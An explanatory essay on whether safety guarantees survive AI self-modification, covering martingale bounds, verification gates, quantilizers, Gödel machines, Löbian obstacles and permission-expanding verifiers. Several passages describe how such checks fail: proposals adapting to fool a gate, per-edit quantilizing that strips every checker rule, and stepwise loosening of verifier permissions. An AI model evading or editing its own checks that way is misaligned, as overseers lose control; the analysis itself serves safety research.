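Steinhardt replied that such a guarantee was possible without mathematical logic, and that he would try martingales first. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler's wealth is a martingale if every bet is fair. Steinhardt's idea was to balance any movement towards failure with a chance of moving away from it, which can limit the total chance of failure over extremely long periods, even if every step involves randomness.

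Other commenters asked what the quantity would be. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit behind the tiling work, tried to fill in the details. Fallenstein imagined the leader of an intergalactic civilization that controls a share X(t) of the universe's resources at time t, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If the share ever falls to 0, it stays there. Suppose the leader finds a strategy under which the share never falls in expectation:

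E[ X(t+1) | Iₜ ] ≥ X(t)

where E stands for the expected value and Iₜ for everything known at time t. Averaging over all the steps up to t shows that the expected value of X(t) is at least X(0). And since X(t) is never more than 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. Therefore

X(0) ≤ E[ X(t) ] ≤ Pr[ X(t) > 0 ]

This holds for every t, and a share that reaches 0 never recovers, so the chance of never failing is at least X(0). For an AI, X would measure some quality that falls to 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe. A system that starts at 0.99 would have at least a 99% chance of lasting for ever, and the number of steps does not appear in the bound. (Steinhardt pointed out that mathematicians call this a submartingale, and that it becomes a supermartingale if 1 stands for failure and 0 for success.)

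The martingale condition allows some risk at every step, but the risk per step can't stay the same forever. Suppose X starts at 0.99 and the first step has a 0.5% chance of sending it to 0. To keep the expected value at 0.99, X must rise to about 0.995 if the step succeeds, which leaves room for only about 0.5% more risk over all later steps. If every step instead carried a one-in-a-million risk, X would have to reach 1 after about 10,000 successful steps, and no further risk would be allowed.

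Fallenstein complained that this mostly restated the problem. It amounted to saying that there should be a positive chance of never failing, without explaining how to achieve it. To make the complaint exact, let X(t) be the probability, given what is known at time t, that the system never fails. This is a martingale for any system, safe or unsafe. A suitable X that starts at 0.99 or more therefore exists exactly when the system has at least a 99% chance of never failing, which is what the developer wanted to know.

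Steinhardt accepted that martingales might only rephrase the problem, but thought this was important because the new phrasing suggests what to try. For example, an AI might take a risk only if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. Its designers would define a function that combines the risk to humanity with information about the world and about what people want, and forbid any action that is expected to make the function's value worse.

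Program verification gives some support to this answer. Every safe program has an invariant, because the property of being a reachable state is always one. Knowing this doesn't help prove a program safe, but looking for an invariant simple enough to check helps a lot. A submartingale is the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant. Like an invariant, it still holds when steps are grouped but may fail when they are split.

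Justifying the probabilities is harder. Yudkowsky could not see what would supply the basic statistical guarantees, and argued that testing could do so only if the cases were independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Otherwise, every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt correctly answered that not all statistical tests need that assumption, since martingale methods were developed for cases that depend on one another. But these methods still need a correct expected value at each step, and a self-modification changes the system that produced the test data. If the estimates are too optimistic by ε at each step, the bound after n steps is only X(0) − nε. With an error of one in a million per step, a million steps would leave no guarantee.

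### An emulated person who edits himself

Steinhardt also questioned whether a self-modifying AI would need formal proofs, given that people reason about their own future behaviour without them. Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment in which a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a program that reproduces his brain, starts modifying itself to become superintelligent while keeping his values. The emulation tries to make billions of mostly small changes and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

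Fallenstein expected one of two results. The emulation might stop working or end up with very different values. Or it might work out how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning can't provide it, and not make a billion changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a person to become confident enough in most of the changes.

Steinhardt didn't think this captured their disagreement. He objected that MIRI's case for studying Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own soundness, was very abstract. The concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but said it isn't reliable enough for this job.

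The dilemma depends on treating billions of changes as billions of separate decisions. A living brain changes constantly as its owner learns, and nobody approves each change. The emulation could likewise approve a learning procedure once and let it make the changes. A single mistake about the procedure could then affect many changes at once, so the number of changes would matter much less. Fallenstein could fairly reply that approving such a procedure is harder than approving one small change, because the procedure must keep working in a mind that its author can't yet understand.

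The dilemma also assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the emulation kept an unmodified copy of itself, and that copy found and reversed 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes, the acceptable risk per change would rise from about one in 100 billion to one in 100 million. That is still far lower than anyone can achieve by thinking carefully. The unmodified copy would have to do the checking, because an emulation whose values had changed would judge the changes by its new values.

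### Can a gate keep the total risk finite?

A process can go on forever with a limited total risk if the risk per step falls fast enough. For example, if the risk at step n is 1%/n², the risks of all the steps add up to about 1.6%. But a gate that accepts fewer harmful changes usually accepts fewer good ones too, and might end up accepting almost nothing.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, studies this trade-off. At step n, the system proposes a change to its parameters. If the change is unsafe, the gate accepts it with probability δₙ. (This differs from the δ above, which is the chance that the step fails, whatever the system proposes.) If the change is safe, the gate accepts it with probability TPRₙ, short for "true positive rate". The gate must meet two conditions:

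δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞  and  TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

The first leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The second rules out a gate that is safe only because it eventually stops accepting anything. In the preprint, every accepted safe change counts as an improvement, even if it does nothing useful.

The main impossibility result concerns gates that classify, which means that they reduce each proposal to a few measured features and accept it if the features look safe. It assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that no set of feature values occurs only among the safe ones. A standard inequality then gives

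TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙᵝ

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different safe and unsafe proposals look. Suppose both kinds follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A gate that lets through 1% of the unsafe changes can accept at most 9% of the safe ones. If it lets through only one unsafe change in a million, it must reject more than 9,999 of every 10,000 safe ones.

From this, Scrivens proves that if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1, a classifying gate cannot meet both conditions. The proof assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same over time, that parameters vary continuously and that the tails of the two curves are not too different. The proof doesn't cover every schedule with a finite total. Scrivens acknowledges that if δₙ falls as slowly as 1/(n(ln n)²), the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

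A second result applies to a fixed number of steps N and a total risk budget B, the sum of all the δₙ. Dividing the budget evenly is best, so the expected number of accepted improvements is at most N times the highest TPR possible at δ = B/N. The preprint calculates this upper bound for bell curves one standard deviation apart and B = 1.

| Proposals (N) | Most improvements a classifier can accept | Share of proposals |
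|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 0.009% |

A budget of 1 allows a lot of risk. If half of a million proposals were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe proposal would be 39%. With a budget of 0.01, the same formula allows at most about two improvements in a million proposals. A companion paper found that safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart in three physical control systems. A separation that small would lower the limit further.

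The preprint constructs a gate that accepts some safe changes and no unsafe ones. It starts from verified parameters θ₀, which keep the system at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If moving the parameters by a distance x moves the system's path by at most Lx, then any parameters within a distance r = m/L of θ₀ are also safe in those scenarios. The gate accepts a change exactly when the new parameters are within r of θ₀, which it can check without a new simulation.

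Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added parameters. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes. But "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, did not double. Scrivens also estimated L by sampling, with a safety factor of five, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. Of 100 changes tested outside the ball, 92 were also safe, so the gate would have rejected many harmless changes.

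Scrivens concludes that gates should verify changes instead of classifying them, but the proofs support only the narrower conclusion that the impossibility comes from using features that mix safe and unsafe changes. The ball gate succeeds because the ball contains no unsafe parameters, so the overlap assumption fails there. A classifier that used the distance from θ₀ as a feature could succeed for the same reason. Better features could therefore avoid the impossibility even without a proof.

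The assumption that the mix of proposals stays the same is also doubtful for a system that learns what its gate accepts. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies proposals that can adapt to the evaluator. It proves that, in full generality, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement. Hiding the gate from the proposing system doesn't remove the problem. Accepted updates can even raise the gate's limited score in every round while the true score falls. In that case the gate's errors all push in one direction, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent.

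### What changes when the steps are counted differently?

Some of the preprint's results do not depend on what counts as a step. If every feature value found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones, a classifier that rejects every unsafe change must also reject every safe one, whether it judges edits or whole versions. Grouping edits into fixed-size blocks also doesn't change whether a sum over steps is finite.

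But the impossibility theorem can stop applying if the blocks grow. Suppose each generation contains twice as many edits as the one before, and the developer allows a risk proportional to 1/n² in generation n. The theorem rules out endless improvement for a gate that judges whole generations. If the gate instead judges each edit, and the developer divides the same allowance evenly among the 2ⁿ edits in each generation, the risk for edit number k is roughly proportional to 1/(k(ln k)²). The total risk is the same, but this is the slow schedule that the theorem doesn't cover. The preprint doesn't include this derivation.

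When the number of steps is fixed, the ceiling depends directly on that number. For example, the developer could submit a million edits individually or as 1,000 versions of 1,000 edits each. According to the table, a gate on edits can accept about 87 edits, while a gate on versions can accept about 18 versions, or 18,000 edits. That is about 200 times as many, but the comparison assumes that unsafe versions are as easy to recognise as unsafe edits, and there is no reason to expect that. If one edit in 1,000 is unsafe, 63% of the versions will contain at least one unsafe edit, and a single unsafe edit may be very hard to notice among 999 safe ones.

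The unit also determines whether the results apply, because they assume continuous changes to parameters and code edits are discrete. Scrivens grants that a classifier may be good enough for up to about 100 steps with a generous budget. Twenty model generations are well within that limit, but training even one of them usually takes more parameter updates than that.

The number of changes the ball gate accepts can be a misleading measure of progress. If every proposal starts from θ₀, the gate can accept infinitely many changes and meet the second condition, although the system never moves further than r from θ₀. To go further, the developer has to verify a new centre and measure a new margin. Scrivens calculates that only 2.3 training updates fit inside one ball for a network with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and 11.6 for the smallest network considered.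 At 2.3 updates per ball, a training run of 1,000 updates in a straight line would need about 435 balls. Halving the size of each update would double the number of updates but not change the number of balls, which depends on the distance travelled.

### One plan or ten actions

The size of a step also matters when a developer limits how hard a system searches for good actions. Jessica Taylor proposed such a limit in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" (2016). A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected score. If the score leaves out something important, that action may be disastrous. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

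With q = 0.1, the quantilizer discards the lower-scoring 90% of the distribution and scales up the rest by a factor of ten, so no action can become more than 1/q = 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost is then at most ten times that of following the base distribution, or at most 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds for any cost, including one the designers never thought of. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the best expected score of any method that guarantees the same bound. According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, a system with q = 1 imitates the base distribution, while full optimization has no such bound.

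The limit applies to each choice. If the system chooses once among whole plans of n actions, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If it quantilizes each action separately, the factors multiply, and a plan can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. For q = 0.1 and n = 10, the two limits are 10 and 10 billion.

Suppose an agent makes ten edits to itself and has ten equally likely candidates for each. For each edit, the candidate that most improves the agent's speed also removes a different one of the checker's ten rules. An agent that picked at random would have a one in 10 billion chance of removing all ten rules. Quantilizing over whole plans with q = 0.1 would raise this to at most one in a billion. If the agent quantilizes each edit separately with the same q, the top tenth contains only the candidate that removes a rule, so the agent is certain to remove all ten.

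If each missing rule did separate damage, quantilizing each edit would cause only ten times as much expected damage as picking at random, because it removes ten rules and random picking removes one on average. The factor of 10 billion applies to harms that need a particular combination of actions. One example from the early discussion of quantilizers is a trading program that buys or sells a share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs them as a program. No single trade is unusual, but the right sequence would encode a dangerous AI.

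A developer could keep the tenfold limit over ten separate choices by choosing each action from the top 79% instead of the top 10%, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1. For 1,000 choices, each action would have to come from the top 99.8%, which is almost no selection at each step. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to commit in advance to either a fixed series of edits or a rule for responding to what it learns along the way.

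MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of base distribution. It also discusses the worry that an agent that only needs a good enough score might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unusual under the base distribution. That protection is weaker if the agent can assemble the maximizer from many small edits, each of them ordinary.

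Self-modification can also change the base distribution. If each generation learns to imitate its predecessor's choices, and the developer then treats the new behaviour as the base, each generation can make an outcome ten times as likely as it was in the previous one. After 20 generations, the guarantee limits the total increase over the original behaviour only to a factor of 10²⁰.

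## What do proof-based designs treat as a step?

A proof can remove the independent risk from a step if the proof's assumptions are true. A proof has to be about something definite, so the designer of a proof-based self-modifying system must decide what each proof covers. In existing designs, this ranges from one machine instruction to everything the system will do from then on.

### One instruction at a time

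Most methods for proving facts about programs assume that code stays fixed while it runs. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped this assumption in "Certified Self-Modifying Code" (2007). Computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, and their method treats code as data, so changing an instruction is an ordinary write to memory and needs no special rule.

The method divides code into blocks, each a sequence of instructions that ends in a jump to another block. Every block has a precondition that must be true whenever the processor starts the block, which includes the block's own instructions being in memory. For each instruction in turn, the proof shows that the processor can execute it and that the condition for the next instruction will then hold. When the block ends, the precondition of the next block must be true. By induction, the proof covers an execution of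 any length.

Suppose a program replaces an instruction that adds 1 with one that adds 2. Any block that relied on the old instruction now has a false precondition, so the proof must show that the program won't jump to that block while the new instruction is in place. Proofs about other blocks still hold if those blocks don't depend on the overwritten memory. Cai and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every line of a proof, to confirm that the method is sound. They also verified a series of examples that run on ordinary processors.

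Later researchers automated part of this work. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser that works out memory-safety properties, for example that a program never writes to memory it shouldn't. Its developers proved the analyser correct and ran it on several of the 2007 examples.

A step can be smaller than one instruction, because a program can overwrite part of an instruction, such as the number in "add 1". *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents what it describes as the first way to write computer-checked proofs of arbitrary properties of real code that does this. So far Buzzetti has verified a toy example in detail and sketched a proof for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs running software. A proof also has to allow for a delay between writing a new instruction and running it, because the processor may still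 hold an old copy in its cache.

Proofs like these could establish that an agent always runs its checker before it carries out a plan. They are much less useful for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, because the instructions that multiply the weights can all be correct whatever the model has learned.

### One switch that can rewrite everything

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has much larger steps. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program spends some of its time on ordinary problems and some on a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs one after another. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the goal and the machine's own initial code. It looks for a piece of code, the switch program, together with a proof of a target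 theorem:

expected utility if the machine runs the switch program now > expected utility if it does not

Utility here is the total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the switch program.

A switch counts as one step and needs one proof, whether it changes a single character or replaces the whole system. The proof must cover everything the new machine can be expected to do later, including its own later switches. It must also cover the alternative of not switching yet, in which the current machine keeps searching and may find a better switch. Schmidhuber therefore described any switch the machine makes as globally optimal, meaning that, given the axioms, it was not worth waiting for a better one.

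This also partly accounts for intermediate states. Suppose a switch program rewrites the planner first and the checker second. Any plan that runs unchecked between the two writes affects the expected utility, so the proof has to include it. But gains can outweigh harms in expected utility, so the target theorem would permit a short period without checks if the later benefits were large enough, unless the developer had written a strict rule against it into the utility function.

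The target theorem is also very hard to prove, because the searcher has to work out what the unmodified machine would do, which depends on the proofs that machine would find later. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, trace this difficulty to limits on what any proof system can establish about itself. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, gives up the proofs and tests its changes.)

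### Building a successor as an ordinary action

In their 2013 work on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action, such as building a successor, only if they can prove that it serves their goal. The name comes from the hope that the design will repeat like a floor tile, with each agent approving successors that use the same criterion.

Fallenstein and Soares simplify the setting to one observation and one action. The action determines both what the agent does in the world and what program it will be afterward. Leaving the code unchanged therefore counts as choosing a successor, just as a complete redesign does.

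In one proof-based design, the agent has a fallback action that its designers trust, such as doing nothing, and a suggester that they don't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

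Now suppose the proposal is to build a successor with the same design. The suggester can prove that this is at least as good as the fallback if it can prove three things:

1. The value of building the successor is the average value of what the successor will do, over everything it might observe.
2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's fallback.
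3. Whatever the successor observes, its actual choice will be at least as good as its fallback.

The first two are facts about the environment and the new fallback. The third follows if whatever the successor proves is true, because the successor departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. The designers used the same reasoning when they decided to trust the first agent.

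### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

Let T be the agent's proof system, and suppose the successor uses it too. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent then needs to prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ that compares a possible action with the fallback. Löb's theorem blocks this. If T can prove □φ → φ, then T can already prove φ itself, whether or not φ is true. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

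1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves that if φ is false, T does not prove φ.
2. Make a new system, T*, by adding to T the assumption that φ is false. T* proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T* contains a contradiction exactly when T proves φ. So T* has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent.
5. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

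If an agent trusted its successor by proving □φ → φ for all these comparisons, it could therefore prove all the comparisons. It could prove that every possible action, including the worst one available, is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so it could not use its proofs to rule out bad actions.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox, an example that doesn't use formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same code. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

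If T is a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the agent can't prove that its future reasoning is sound, so it can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. But it can't justify delay either, so it presses the button. Any change that lets the agent justify safe rewrites must not also let it justify putting off the button. Using probabilities instead of proofs is not enough by itself. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but it is open to almost the same paradox.

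### How many rewrites can an agent justify?

One way around Löb's theorem is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its predecessor. For example, T₀ could be ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ could be Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't justify another. A designer could start with a higher number but would have to choose it in advance.

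This limit depends on the number of rewrites, not their size. Seven model versions might last a developer for years, while an agent could use up seven file edits in a minute. That would give the agent a reason to bundle thousands of edits into one rewrite, even if smaller changes would be easier to check.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more promising result, an infinite sequence of sound proof systems in which each system can trust the *next* one about a limited class of statements. This lets an agent justify any number of rewrites. The class contains statements that a condition holds at every time, where a computer can check the condition separately for each time. One example is "for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t", which is a safety property in Lamport's sense. "Someone eventually presses the button" is a liveness property and does not have the required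 form.

In the discussion of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted a single criterion for large and small changes. An AI might gain a lot from many small self-modifications, and he preferred not to treat them as a special case. With one criterion, the AI would need to reconsider only a small part of its proof for a small local change. He also wanted to avoid wrenching changes at each self-modification, such as a change in the mathematics the AI believes. The sequence from T₇ down to T₀ has this problem because every rewrite gives up some axioms.

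Steinhardt doubted that an AI needed general trust in its successors, since it could choose successors that were easy to verify and require each proposal to come with its own proof of safety. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this idea. The first AI in a line of a million can't examine the design of the last, which much smarter systems will have built. It has to reason that the last AI will be safe because each one builds only safe successors, and this kind of reasoning runs into Löb's theorem.

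So they disagreed partly about what the claim should cover. If each agent verifies only the program it is about to run, it can reason about that program in detail. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when the first agent has to prove that all later approvals will be correct.

### A proof for each successor

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) shows how to weaken that requirement. In Payor's example, a program has to decide whether to take some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in the line of successors to take the chocolate.

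The natural definition is that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (To avoid circularity, Payor states this as a condition on every finite chain of successors.) Suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y only if T proves that Y is good. To prove that this program is itself good, T would have to prove

□good(Y) → good(Y)

for every Y. But Y could be a program that refuses chocolate, so that good(Y) is plainly false. Then T would have to prove that it never proves this falsehood, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

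Payor changes the definition. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and T can *prove* that each successor it accepts is good in this same sense. Using good′ for the new definition, T has to prove

□good′(Y) → □good′(Y)

This is trivially true, so the program can accept an exact copy of itself. It also accepts every successor that the original program would have accepted.

With the old definition, one proof had to cover the whole line of successors. With the new one, the proof shows that the program takes the chocolate and will accept a successor only if there is a proof about that successor. The induction along the line happens outside the system, where a person who believes that everything T proves is true can go from each proof to the next and conclude that every successor takes the chocolate. The program itself never has to prove that T is sound. In the general form of a safety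 claim, the soundness of T is one of the assumptions, A.

Payor calls the solution brittle and says that someone proposed the idea about 13 years earlier. The solution works because the new definition requires exactly the kind of proof that the program was already looking for. If another program instead accepts a successor when it finds a proof that a proof exists, T would need to prove □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y) to accept that program, and the old obstacle returns. Even a small, harmless change in how a successor searches for proofs can therefore prevent the original program from accepting it.

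Abram Demski, who has continued the tiling research, has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and he thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to prove that every action is safe.

### Limiting everything the system can reach

A valid proof about every step can still be inadequate if it proves the wrong property. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines whether an agent that modifies itself only when it can prove that its utility will immediately increase will still be able to learn after many such changes.

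Learning here means that some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the source of data, for the agent to get close to the best model in its family. Whether this is possible depends on the family's capacity, which is often measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no" have a VC dimension of three, because they can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't label any four points in all sixteen. A family with higher capacity can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more examples.

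Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if a single finite limit applies to the capacity of every family the agent can reach. It isn't enough for each family to have a finite capacity. Suppose every edit raises the VC dimension by one and fits the current data at least as well. If the utility function rewards capacity even slightly, each edit provably raises utility, so the agent accepts it. After any number of edits, the agent could still learn with enough examples, but no fixed number is enough for every stage because the capacity keeps growing.

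They propose a gate with two conditions. The first requires a clear improvement on validation data, examples that the agent didn't use for training:

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

The second requires the new model to belong to a family with capacity at most K, which the developer chooses before seeing the validation data. The number ε is large enough that, with high probability, the validation error of *every* model in the family is within ε of its true error. Each of the two measurements could be wrong by up to ε, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ means a true improvement of at least τ.

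The chance that the guarantee fails does not grow with the number of edits, because one statement covers the whole family of models at once, however many of them the agent tries and however it chooses them. Scrivens's ball gate similarly verifies a region first and then lets the system move within it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the two-part gate accepted a few early edits and then no more. Agents without the gate kept modifying themselves, and their errors on new data grew.

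Step size still affects which changes get through. Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one, so an edit must lower the validation error by at least five points. An edit that lowers it from 30% to 24% passes. If the agent splits the same change into six edits that each lower the error by one point, the gate rejects the first one. The gate can also accept at most 20 edits, because the error can't fall by more than 100 points. The paper doesn't include these calculations, but they follow from its rule.

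The theorem assumes that the data always come from the same distribution, and the main analysis allows only one kind of modification at a time. These are strong assumptions for a system that improves itself while in use. A model that learns reliably can also learn something harmful. Going over the capacity limit doesn't mean that learning will fail, because the theorem concerns the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks often do well on real data with far more capacity than such guarantees allow.

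### Do the theorems of Rice and Gödel rule out lasting guarantees?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI will stay safe. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

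In this preprint, a step is any computable rule Φ that turns one program into another, whether it changes one line or everything. Under some technical conditions, including that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The result is Rice's theorem applied to a new property, "keeps its status under Φ".

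The proof appears to be correct, but it concerns an algorithm that has to handle every possible program, and developers can choose which programs to allow. Steinhardt and Fallenstein agreed on this point in 2013, although they disagreed about Löb's theorem. Steinhardt imagined an AI that must prove, before replacing the part of its code that chooses actions, that the new version will eventually always score higher. No algorithm can settle this for all replacements. But the AI can divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and list every transition between groups that might be possible. An algorithm can check this finite model completely. If the claim holds for the model, even with some transitions that never occur in the real program, it also holds for the real program.

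An agent's checker could be even simpler, such as a list of folders in which plans may delete files. A gate can compare the new list with the old one and reject any addition, and no theorem about arbitrary programs prevents this.

Gumbau Mezquita also draws two conclusions that the theorem does not support. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will still be safe after the next step. The proof does not establish this because it relies on programs that were unsafe to begin with. The preprint's own illustration is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ removes every output except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them.

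The preprint's other conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing, has a counterexample. Keep the same definition of safe, and let each new version begin by running the old one on input 0. If the result is 0, the new version never outputs anything. Otherwise, it adds 1 to whatever the old version would output. This rule satisfies the conditions of the theorem, because it turns a program that always outputs 0 into one that never outputs anything. But a program that always outputs 1 has successors that always output 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and a short induction proves that every version is safe. (This counterexample has no published source.) A counting program is not a general AI, but the preprint's argument doesn't depend on intelligence, so that difference doesn't rule out the counterexample.

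Some of the preprint's other statements are closer to the 2013 reply. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system, although this may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the theorem may not apply if developers permit only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this restriction would limit self-improvement somewhat.

Gödel's theorem implies that, in any given proof system, some safe programs have no proof of safety, so a gate that requires proofs will reject them. Steinhardt did not find this very restrictive. Fallenstein pointed out that the Löbian obstacle is a different problem, because it blocks changes that the designers themselves can see are safe.

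The preprint makes a stronger case about verifiers that see only what a system does on finitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if such a verifier always accepts a program whose observed behaviour is correct, someone who knows which inputs it will examine at each step can construct a sequence of programs that behave correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. The verifier then accepts every version, even though all of them are unsafe. This limit does not apply to a verifier that reads the code.

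There can also be a gap between steps, when a new version starts work before the verifier has finished checking it and so runs uncertified. Waiting for the verifier closes the gap, and waiting is easier if a step is a yearly model release than if it is a file edit.

### Changing what the verifier can accept

All these guarantees depend on the procedure that accepts or rejects changes, and a self-modifying system may be able to change that procedure too. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes getting better at finding acceptable solutions from changing which solutions are acceptable, though either can raise a benchmark score.

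Lu defines two sets of tasks. A system's native reach contains the tasks for which some solution would pass with the default permissions. Its frontier contains the tasks for which some solution would pass with any permissions the current rules allow. Neither set depends on whether the system is likely to find such a solution.

In Lu's experiment, an agent repairs small programs built from logic gates. The larger programs take eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven gates, each either AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The old rules let the agent change only the four gates next to the inputs, so it can produce 3⁴ = 81 different functions. If the agent can change all seven gates, it can produce 3⁷ = 2,187.

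Lu compared an agent that tries programs in a fixed order with one that also learns from counterexamples. With all seven gates editable, the first needed 1,094 calls to the verifier on average and the second about 10. But both could solve exactly the same 2,187 tasks. (The second agent also filtered candidates by itself, so it did not save a proportional amount of computing.)

Changing the permissions has a different effect, because no program allowed under the old rules can solve one of the new tasks, however well the agent searches. This task is to output 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. Under the old rules, the final gate is always AND. Suppose the first four inputs are 1 and the others are 0, so the correct output is 1. Every kind of gate turns two 0s into 0, so the second half of the program gives 0, and the final AND gate therefore gives 0 as well.

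Lu proves that a successor stays within the old frontier if two conditions hold. Its verifier must not accept any record (the evidence a verifier examines, such as the final program) that the old verifier would have rejected for the same task. Its default permissions must also admit only records that the old rules could have admitted. If the successor's native reach goes beyond the old frontier, at least one of these conditions has failed.

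Knowing which component changed is not always informative. Moving a check from the harness to the final verifier alters both files, but the same solutions pass. Running a randomised verifier several times independently and taking the majority vote makes it more reliable without changing which tasks it accepts. A gate that counted every edit to the verifier as an expansion would reject both changes. A single edit to a permissions file, however, can make new tasks solvable.

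A developer who applies Lu's condition to one step at a time can still miss an expansion. Suppose the first successor raises the maximum number of editable gates from four to seven but leaves the default unchanged. Its default is still within the old maximum, so it passes. The second successor makes all seven gates editable by default. This is within its predecessor's maximum, so it passes too, although the original rules would not have allowed it. Comparing the second successor with the original system would reveal the expansion. To catch it at the first step, the developer has to compare the maximum permissions as well as the defaults.

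## What do test-based designs treat as a step?

A gate can also run the modified system and observe what it does. This requires no axioms and can work for neural networks, but the results cover only the cases tested. Designers of test-based systems disagree about how much should change between tests. One proposal adds a single piece of knowledge at a time, while the best-known working systems test a whole new agent.

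### The case for small, reversible changes

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that researchers usually ask whether a given agent can prove a given modification beneficial and safe, without asking where modifications come from or how the agent becomes able to judge them. They were also sceptical of proofs, because a system could prove every change correct by the standard of a utility function that was flawed from the start.

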